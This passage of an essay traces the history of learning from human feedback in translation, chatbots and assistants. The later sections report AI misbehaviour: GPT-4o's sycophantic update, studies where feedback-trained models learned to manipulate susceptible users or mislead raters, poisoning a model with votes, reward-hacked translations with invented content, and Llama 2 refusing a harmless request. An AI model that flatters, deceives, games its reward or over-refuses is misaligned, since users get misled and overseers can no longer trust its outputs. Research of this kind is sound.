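Human evaluation therefore became standard in dialogue research, but it had its own problems, which Li, Weston and Roller (2019) tried to solve in *ACUTE-EVAL*. People comparing two single replies can't tell whether a chatbot keeps repeating itself. They can if they score a whole conversation, but raters use the scale differently, and the first chatbot they meet affects how they score the next.

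In ACUTE-EVAL, a person instead reads two complete conversations side by side and judges which of two speakers is better. The researchers tested 13 wordings of the question on conversations with an obvious winner. When they asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", 87.5% of people gave the same answer, compared with 70.8% for a question about who would be more fun to talk to. They also discarded the answers of workers who failed a control question or never gave a reason for their choice.

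Human judgement could change which research looked successful. In a 2018 chatbot competition, one system did best on automatic metrics, but a different one won the contest, which was decided by human ratings. Nearly all the teams had built chatbots that wrote their own replies, but in comparisons using ACUTE-EVAL, people preferred a chatbot that chose its replies from a stored list to all the ones that wrote their own.

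Li and colleagues also had each chatbot talk to itself, so that people only had to judge the conversations. The ranking stayed the same except for one chatbot that broke down when it talked to itself. According to *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), Facebook used this cheaper method to choose some of BlenderBot's settings and saved conversations with people for the final test.

Choosing settings this way is a weak form of learning from human feedback, because the judgements affect which chatbot is kept. But it is hard to tell from a choice between two whole conversations which replies were good, so the method is better for comparing a few chatbots than for training one. OpenAI's contractors judged individual outputs, which gave the reward model a much more direct signal.

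BLEU may have discouraged human feedback in translation, but the lack of a reliable metric did not lead chatbot researchers to train on comparisons.

### Improving one task or following any instruction

Translation and chatbot researchers also had different goals from OpenAI. Translation researchers wanted better translations, and even a perfect reward would have given them only a better translator. Chatbot researchers wanted enjoyable conversation. OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to carry out whatever a customer asked.

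That broader goal makes human judgement much harder to avoid. Researchers can collect references and agree on a metric for one task, but not for every request a user might type. Rewarding good answers to all of them requires a judge that can assess almost anything, and in 2020 only people could do that.

Several of the researchers behind the recipe came to human feedback through AI safety. They were looking for ways to give AI systems goals that nobody can write as a formula, which is part of the alignment problem. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, a year before they and their colleagues trained programs on people's choices between video clips. While translation researchers were using an automatic score in place of human judgments, this group hid the scores of Atari games from its programs to test whether human choices could replace them.

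In this view, games and summaries were trials of a method intended for more capable systems. In 2021, Askell and colleagues made an assistant the test case, and their title calls it a "laboratory for alignment". They wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless. A general assistant is a demanding test of these qualities because people can ask it for anything, including things it should refuse to do.

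The motive alone did not produce a general assistant. OpenAI also worked on one task at a time in 2019 and 2020, and its summary models only wrote summaries. GPT-3 made a broader goal realistic by showing that one model could attempt many tasks.

### A route to generality without human ratings

By late 2021, researchers could also make language models more general without human ratings, by using instruction tuning. They rewrote examples from existing datasets for many tasks as instructions with answers, then fine-tuned a model on all of them.

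In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained FLAN by fine-tuning a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 datasets phrased as natural-language instructions. They then tested it on kinds of task left out of that training. When neither model was given worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. FLAN's performance depended on the number of training datasets, the size of the model and the use of natural-language instructions.

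*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, which often outperformed models many times its size. The team trained it with free computing credits from Google and tested it on a French public supercomputer. Researchers who had a pretrained model could therefore pursue generality without a large company's budget and without collecting human comparisons of outputs.

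Instruction tuning still left a need for human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets and compared the results with InstructGPT. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%. The researchers noted that public datasets favour tasks a computer can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

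## Did hostile and careless users make live feedback unusable?

People who ask for a story or advice can usually judge whether the answer helped. OpenAI could have trained InstructGPT on its customers' ratings, but it paid contractors to judge the answers instead. One explanation is that nobody can safely train on feedback from the public, because anyone can type abuse into a chatbot or click a button without reading the answer.

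Bad feedback has several causes. Some users try to corrupt a system by praising its worst answers, and others provoke it for fun. Many click carelessly. Some sincerely rate the wrong thing. For example, eBay's customers may have rated the product instead of its translation.

Collecting more feedback reliably corrects only for carelessness. Suppose 30% of voters click at random and the rest always choose the better of two answers. The better answer gets about 85% of the votes, and with enough votes it is clearly the winner. If the 30% deliberately choose the worse answer instead, the better one still wins with 70%, but attackers can concentrate on one subject until they outnumber everyone else voting on it. More feedback also doesn't cancel out the ratings of users who sincerely judge the product rather than the answer.

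### What happened to Tay

The standard warning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and other messaging services in March 2016. It wrote in the style of a teenage girl, and its profile claimed it got smarter as people talked to it, according to AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). It soon posted racist and sexist messages, and Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune that it had denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known game developer. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day and blamed a "coordinated effort" by users, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016).

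It is less clear how much of this Tay had learned. A press report in the AI Incident Database traces many of the worst posts to a "repeat after me" function that users exploited, and a chatbot can repeat a sentence on request without learning anything. eWEEK noted that some remarks parroted users while others appeared to be Tay's own. Tay is therefore good evidence that some people will attack a public chatbot as soon as it appears, but weaker evidence about what happens when a system trains on ratings.

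In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues considered it too risky to update a live system directly from users' feedback, and gave Tay as perhaps the clearest example of what can go wrong. Jaques and colleagues cited press coverage of Tay twice in their 2020 work, once as a reason to train offline and once as a reason to remove profanities from their log.

Because of this caution, the MIT chatbots overvalued replies that nobody had tried, a mistake that live users would have corrected. But a developer can also retrain in batches and check the feedback in between, as OpenAI did for summaries and Meta planned to do with BlenderBot 3.

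### How to tell helpers from trolls

Before using the public's feedback, Meta needed a way to filter it. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested several filters on a simple task, training a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. They took messages that crowd workers had labelled as safe or unsafe and divided them among simulated users, about ten to each. Half the users were helpers, whose labels were correct. The other half were trolls of various types. The most ordinary type reversed 80% of its labels, which made about 40% of all the labels wrong.

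The filters use cross-validation. The researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all parts but one, and treated a user's label in the remaining part as suspicious if it disagreed with the model's prediction. One filter removes only the suspicious labels. Another first removes everything from users whose labels are suspicious too often, then removes the suspicious labels that remain. The table shows the finished classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, where guessing would give 50%.

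| What the trolls did | No filter | Suspicious labels removed | Suspicious users and labels removed | All trolls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Reversed most labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Reversed most labels, on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Labelled everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Labelled everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
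| Gave mostly random labels | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Sent only difficult unsafe messages, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at the whole user helps because anyone can make one odd judgement, while eight in ten suggests a habit. A softer version of the idea gives each label x a trust score:

score = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · g

Here f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets their relative weight. Suppose a user labels a message safe and the model gives that label a probability of 60%. With α = 0.5, the label scores 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.40 if they average 0.2. A filter that removes labels scoring below 0.5 would keep the label in the first case and remove it in the second. This version cut the error from ordinary trolls to 15% and did no harm when there were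 no trolls.

No filter helped against the trolls in the last row, and most made things worse. Ju and colleagues suspected that one cause was a lack of correctly labelled examples of the kind of message these trolls sent. A model that has only seen such messages labelled safe will tend to label them safe too.

Random labels did the least damage and were among the easiest to filter. But none of the simulated users sincerely applied a different standard, which may have been the problem at eBay. If most users did so, the model would learn their standard, and the filter would discard labels from the few people who had followed the intended one. The training sets were also tiny, at 200 messages, because the researchers wanted the task to be difficult.

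### What BlenderBot 3 collected from the public

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety classifier and a keyword list that checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If the message or the reply looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and choose a reason for disliking it. Meta did not update the model during conversations.

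The release eventually produced over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 items of feedback. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of the conversations met this definition. Crowd workers judged 55% of users' messages in the adversarial conversations to be bad, compared with 25% in the others.

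The same users' votes were much better than their messages. The researchers had three crowd workers judge each of a sample of the chatbot's replies and compared the majority opinion with the user's vote:

| User's vote on the reply | Workers rated it good, standard conversations | Workers rated it good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No vote | 84.8% | 76.6% |
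| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

In both groups, the workers gave much lower ratings to the replies that users had disliked. They would have preferred those replies if hostile users had voted to mislead. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was probably genuine. Someone who insults a chatbot may still say honestly whether its reply made sense.

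The votes were noisy, though. The workers saw nothing wrong with about half of the replies that users had called nonsensical, and a thumbs up added little information because most replies were good. Users also voted on fewer than one reply in 20.

Xu and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether a reply was good. One trained on 94,428 user votes was right 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose votes looked suspicious raised its accuracy only to 82.0%. A model trained on 22,928 judgements from paid workers reached 88.8%, though it had an advantage because paid workers also supplied the test labels. Even so, if trolls had been the main problem with the votes, a filter designed to find them should probably have helped more.

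The votes were more useful for training a reward model, which could then label every reply in the log, than for training the chatbot directly. The researchers tested this on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot by making good replies more probable and bad ones less probable. They scored the results with a reward model trained on paid judgements, user votes and safety data. The original chatbot scored 83.3%, and training directly on the votes raised this to 85.1%. Using labels from a reward model trained only on the votes raised it to 89.5%, close to the 90.4% achieved with the reward model that also used paid judgements. Training the chatbot to imitate users' messages lowered the score to 79.0%.

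The full-sized successor, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. It also learned from paid judgements, so the result doesn't prove that the public's votes alone would have been enough. But the chatbot improved despite having many hostile users.

### Did attacks spoil the earlier experiments?

Most of the translation and dialogue experiments of 2016 to 2021 got their feedback from simulations, students, recruited users or paid crowd workers, so they did not have to deal with a hostile public. The main exceptions were the eBay and MIT experiments.

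Kreutzer and colleagues could not rule out that some eBay users gave deliberately false ratings, but they reported no evidence of an attack. In 2020 they blamed the level of noise in the ratings. At MIT, filtering removed only about 2% of the exchanges, and the researchers attributed the chatbots' low ratings mainly to repetition.

Hostile users are therefore a much better explanation for why researchers avoided live updates than for why the results were disappointing. They may also have discouraged companies from trying to learn from the public at all, but that effect is hard to measure because an experiment that a company decides against produces no results.

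### What changed when OpenAI hired its raters

Hiring raters removed most of the abuse, because a contractor who has passed a screening test and wants to keep the job has little reason to sabotage the data. Carelessness remained a risk, so OpenAI supervised its raters closely in its work on summaries.

But hiring also replaced the judgements of the product's users with those of about 40 contractors. A contractor has to guess from the wording of a request what the advice is for, which the customer who asked already knows. Shuster and colleagues argued for public releases partly because paid workers may not share the interests of ordinary users.

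Meta trained BlenderBot 3's safety classifier on public datasets, mostly written by crowd workers. Its F1 scores for finding unsafe messages ranged from 80 to 94 on those datasets, but it scored 51 on conversations from the public release. This comparison makes the classifier look worse than it was, because any unsafe reply in the released conversations was one it had already missed. The release gave Meta examples from hostile users that its paid workers had not supplied. After training on labelled examples from the release, a new classifier scored 98 on them and did about as well as the old one on most of the public datasets.

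### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

By 2025, OpenAI was also training on its users' votes. On 24 and 25 April that year, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

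OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted votes, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher overall, 1.20 to 1.05, when votes count half as much as the main reward, but the flattering answer scores higher, 1.50 to 1.40, when they count equally.

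OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much of the change came from the votes. The update also included fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT remembers its users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

None of this required an attack. Users gave good ratings to answers they liked, and a filter that looks for unusual voters would not have flagged them. Their ratings were sincere, but they reflected how an answer felt at that moment, which was the wrong thing to measure.

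OpenAI's tests had a similar weakness. Before the release, it tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it according to measures that included their votes. Votes therefore helped to both train and approve the model, much as BLEU had served as both reward and test in translation. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the user results were good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases.

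### Models that learn to mislead their judges

Stronger optimisation can lead a model to exploit users' weaknesses. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise them and behave normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the problem.

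Paid raters can also reward wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check a model's answers within a time limit. Training on human feedback made the model more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. Nobody had told the model to deceive, but it was rewarded when its answers looked right, and the raters did not have time to check whether they were.

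Deliberate attacks also remain possible. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), by Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, showed in experiments that a single user could plant false information in a model just by writing prompts and voting on its answers. After training on those votes, the model repeated the false information to other users.

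## Which of the earlier ideas came back after 2022?

Several methods that translation and dialogue researchers had tried before ChatGPT came back after 2022, including votes, which OpenAI used in 2025. Citations give some evidence of whether later researchers took a method from the earlier work or rediscovered it, but people can cite a paper without using it, or use an idea without knowing where it came from.

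### The KL penalty began with melodies and molecules

Of the earlier ideas that came back, the KL penalty is the easiest to trace. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues trained recurrent networks to write melodies and to design drug-like molecules, written as strings of characters. A network trained only to predict the next note produced tunes that wandered. Rules of music theory could supply a reward, but they don't cover everything that makes a melody pleasant. The researchers therefore kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalised the new one for diverging from it, using the same formula that later appeared in the assistant recipe. Listeners found the new melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's, and more of the molecules were chemically valid.

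The penalty came from KL control, a branch of control theory. Earlier KL control methods had penalised a policy for departing from its previous version or from random choice. *Sequence Tutor* instead penalised departures from a network trained on real data. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues used the penalty for a new purpose, to keep a chatbot close to realistic replies when it could learn only from a fixed log.

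Ziegler and colleagues cite both papers and say they are following them, so they inherited the idea. Their raters judged only whether a story continuation was happy or descriptive, so they relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

Two training runs with the same penalty could end up at very different distances from the original model. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let the computer adjust the strength of the penalty, c, as training went on:

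c ← c · (1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

If the target is 8 and the divergence is 8.4, e is 0.05 and the penalty grows by 0.5%. At a divergence of 10 or more, the penalty grows by the maximum of 2% per step.

### REINFORCE in place of PPO

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO, which usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic that predicts the reward. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that language models don't need most of PPO's components. They worked at the company Cohere, and one of them, Julia Kreutzer, had led the translation experiments of 2017 and 2018.

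PPO treats each token as a separate action. It also limits the size of each update, because large updates can ruin a policy that starts from random settings. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are steadier. In these experiments, PPO's limit took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly improved the results.

REINFORCE needs no critic and can treat a whole answer as one action. Ahmadian and colleagues credit this view of text generation to the 2017 papers by Kreutzer and by Nguyen. They also tested REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a version that Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019. RLOO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. If four answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best has a baseline of 0.4 and an advantage of +0.4,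 while the worst has a baseline of 0.6 and an advantage of −0.4.

The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters on OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's conversations. They then used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' answers beat the reference answers in the datasets. RAFT, one of the methods in the table, trains only on the highest-scoring answer.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia model | Conversations, Pythia model | Conversations, Llama model |
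|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| REINFORCE, minus the running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RAFT, best of four answers | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The Llama column probably makes PPO look weaker than it is. The PPO model's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that this run went wrong. No human raters checked GPT-4's verdicts, either. But REINFORCE, a simpler method, also beat PPO in the other two columns.

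Looking back, Ahmadian and colleagues say REINFORCE got its reputation for failing on language from evidence on models with random or weak starting points. Some of the work they cite started from networks trained on human text, as *Sequence Tutor* notes, so "weak" here has to mean weak by the standards of a large language model.

Sampling several answers was also known to help, since Kiegeland and Kreutzer got their best translation results that way in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites *Back to Basics* along with newer methods related to REINFORCE, including one from 2025 that trains the model on outputs from its older versions.

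### Training only on the best outputs

At eBay, Kreutzer and colleagues had tried supervised training on the well-rated translations, which they called "bandit-to-supervised conversion". They were surprised by how hard it was to beat.

*RAFT* (2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, applies a similar idea to large models. The model writes K answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on the selected answers before starting again. Suppose the model gives the best kind of answer 10% of the time. With K = 4, at least one such answer appears for about 34% of prompts. If the model learned to reproduce the selected answers exactly, the next round would raise that share to about 81%.

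Keeping only eBay's five-star translations meant discarding titles, whereas RAFT keeps every prompt and discards the worse answers to it, so the model learns directly what a better answer looks like. The eBay system was also imitating a stronger system, while RAFT's model learns from its own outputs and depends on the reward model to pick the good ones.

RAFT is fragile because it trains only on the highest-scoring answer, and one wrong score can change which answer that is. When Ahmadian and colleagues added large random errors to the rewards, RAFT lost much more reward than RLOO.

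Ahmadian and colleagues describe this family of methods as bandit-to-supervised conversion under another name, and cite the eBay study and Lawrence and Riezler's work on database queries as earlier successes. Kreutzer, who took part in the earlier research, co-wrote the paper, so this is a first-hand account of the connection, but it doesn't establish that RAFT's developers got the idea from translation. Ahmadian and colleagues also slightly overstate the eBay study's success, since the star ratings themselves had contributed nothing.

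### Learning from one judged answer at a time

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer, whereas DPO requires pairs of answers. The method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

For each answer, KTO computes r = log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)), which is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model ρ. The reference point z is the KL divergence between the two models. Training raises the value

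- σ(s(r − z)) for a good answer
- σ(s(z − r)) for a bad answer

where s sets how quickly the value levels off, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose s = 1, z = 0.2 and training has doubled the probability of a good answer. Then r is 0.69 and the value is 0.62. If the model achieved this by changing its behaviour indiscriminately, so that z also rose to 0.69, the value would be only 0.5. The model therefore has to find out what in particular makes the answer good.

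The reference point plays a similar role to the baseline in REINFORCE, which translation researchers had used with single ratings. But KTO also gives little weight to answers with extreme values of r. If an answer is labelled good but the model has become very unlikely to produce it, the label may be wrong, so it has little effect on training. This helps with noisy feedback, but the model may fail to learn from difficult examples that are correctly labelled.

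KTO did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers started from the supervised version of Zephyr, which scored 39.0 on school mathematics problems. DPO raised the score to 40.0 and KTO to 53.5. KTO still reached 50.0 with only one of the two answers to each prompt used for training. The differences on tests of general knowledge and programming were under a point.

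On OpenAssistant's data, KTO with one answer per prompt used 72% less data than KTO with all the answers. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

These results show that feedback doesn't have to come in pairs. They are weaker evidence about casual ratings from users, because the researchers made most of their labels by splitting existing comparisons, calling the preferred answer good and the other bad. The judges had therefore usually seen an alternative before an answer got its label, while people rating product titles on eBay had not.

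KTO looks like an independent rediscovery. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite the 2018 translation study with students once, as an example of human feedback improving translation. For earlier work on good-or-bad signals, they cite recommender systems and unlikelihood training, a 2019 method that makes unwanted text less probable.

### Rewards that rise while quality falls

The eBay system had learned to score well on a reward model that was poor from the beginning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied what happens with reward models that work at first.

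Measuring this with people would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so the researchers treated one reward model as the "gold standard" and trained other reward models on comparisons it labelled. They then optimised against the trained models and checked the results with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, whether they used reinforcement learning or generated many answers and picked the one the trained model scored highest.

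For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the formula

R = d · (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. With α = 2 and β = 1, the score is 2 at a divergence of 1 and peaks at about 2.7 when the divergence is 7.4. At a divergence of 25 it is back to about 1.95, and at 55 the whole gain has gone. A developer who looks only at the trained reward model's score can miss the peak.

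*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The formula also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. The effect of the amount of human data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect.

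Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, describe a broader problem that they call objective mismatch. A reward model can predict people's choices well, and a policy can earn high rewards from it, without the finished assistant doing better on other tests. For example, Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, because its safety training had carried over to a harmless request. This position paper doesn't measure how common such failures are.

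Lambert and Calandra took the term from robotics and control, where a model that predicts its surroundings accurately isn't always the most useful for a task. Their history of RLHF goes from simulated control tasks to the work of Ziegler and colleagues and omits the translation experiments. By 2020, OpenAI had also found over-optimisation in its own summaries. Researchers would probably have found the problem without eBay, since anyone who optimises hard against an imperfect score is likely to encounter it.

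### Learning from users' replies

The MIT chatbots learned from laughter, sentiment and the length of conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) returns to ordinary conversations as training data, but uses what people write about the answers, such as corrections or requests for changes. It also uses each user's earlier conversations to learn what that person wants. The paper reports clear improvements over strong alternatives in results for individual users, and gains on reasoning tasks.

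This is closer to the Facebook experiment of 2016, in which crowd workers commented on answers about films, than to the MIT rewards. Unlike "haha", a comment such as "make it shorter" describes a better answer. Assistants also get far more such comments than small-talk chatbots do, because people use assistants to get something done.

The training data was still a fixed collection, as it had been at MIT. The paper predicts major gains from a system that keeps learning from new conversations, but does not test one. Such a system would face the risks that led earlier researchers to avoid live updates, as well as those OpenAI encountered with GPT-4o.

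### Feedback training returns to translation

Translation researchers eventually built the reward models that their first experiments had lacked. These were quality estimation models, which predict how good a translation is without using a reference translation. They learn from human scores of machine translations, which researchers had collected for evaluation. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used these models' predictions as rewards.

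They cite both 2018 studies by Kreutzer and colleagues and explain why that line of work had stalled. In their view, the few attempts with real feedback covered limited situations or used very little data, so the systems never had a good model of what people prefer.

The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and NLLB, a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model, on existing translations. They then applied RAFT, choosing the best of eight translations of each sentence. The table shows average scores on BLEURT, a learned metric that agrees with human judgement more closely than BLEU does. The better-resourced languages were English, German and Chinese. The other tests were between Ukrainian and either English or Czech.

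| Model and languages | Before feedback | RAFT | RAFT, excluding obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, better-resourced | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| NLLB, better-resourced | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| Llama 2, Ukrainian | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| NLLB, Ukrainian | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

In the last row, plain RAFT made the translations much worse while the reward kept rising. The reward model scored certain bad translations too highly. It gave 2.84 to a correct translation of a Chinese heading about drinking Red Label whisky, but 5.60 to one that added five invented rules, and 4.58 to one in German, even though the task was to translate into English. Once RAFT had selected a few such outputs, the model trained on them and produced more.

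The remedy was to disqualify any translation that was in the wrong language or far too long or short for its source. This doesn't catch fluent translations of normal length that contain invented content. Even so, people who compared translations confirmed the improvement, though the systems scored below the best entries in the 2022 WMT competition. Larger and pretrained starting models gained more from feedback, which again suggests that the 2017 networks' starting abilities limited their gains.

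Researchers have also trained large translation models directly on preferences. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues introduced one method for this, contrastive preference optimisation, in 2024. It belongs to the same family as DPO.

Learned metrics become less trustworthy as tests when they are used as rewards, as happened earlier with BLEU. In one experiment by He and colleagues, COMET rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT, another learned metric, fell by 18. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic scores may favour systems that use quality estimation to choose among their own translations. The official WMT25 ranking relies on human judges instead. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on human evaluation of translation, lists the organisers' forthcoming WMT26 report as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".
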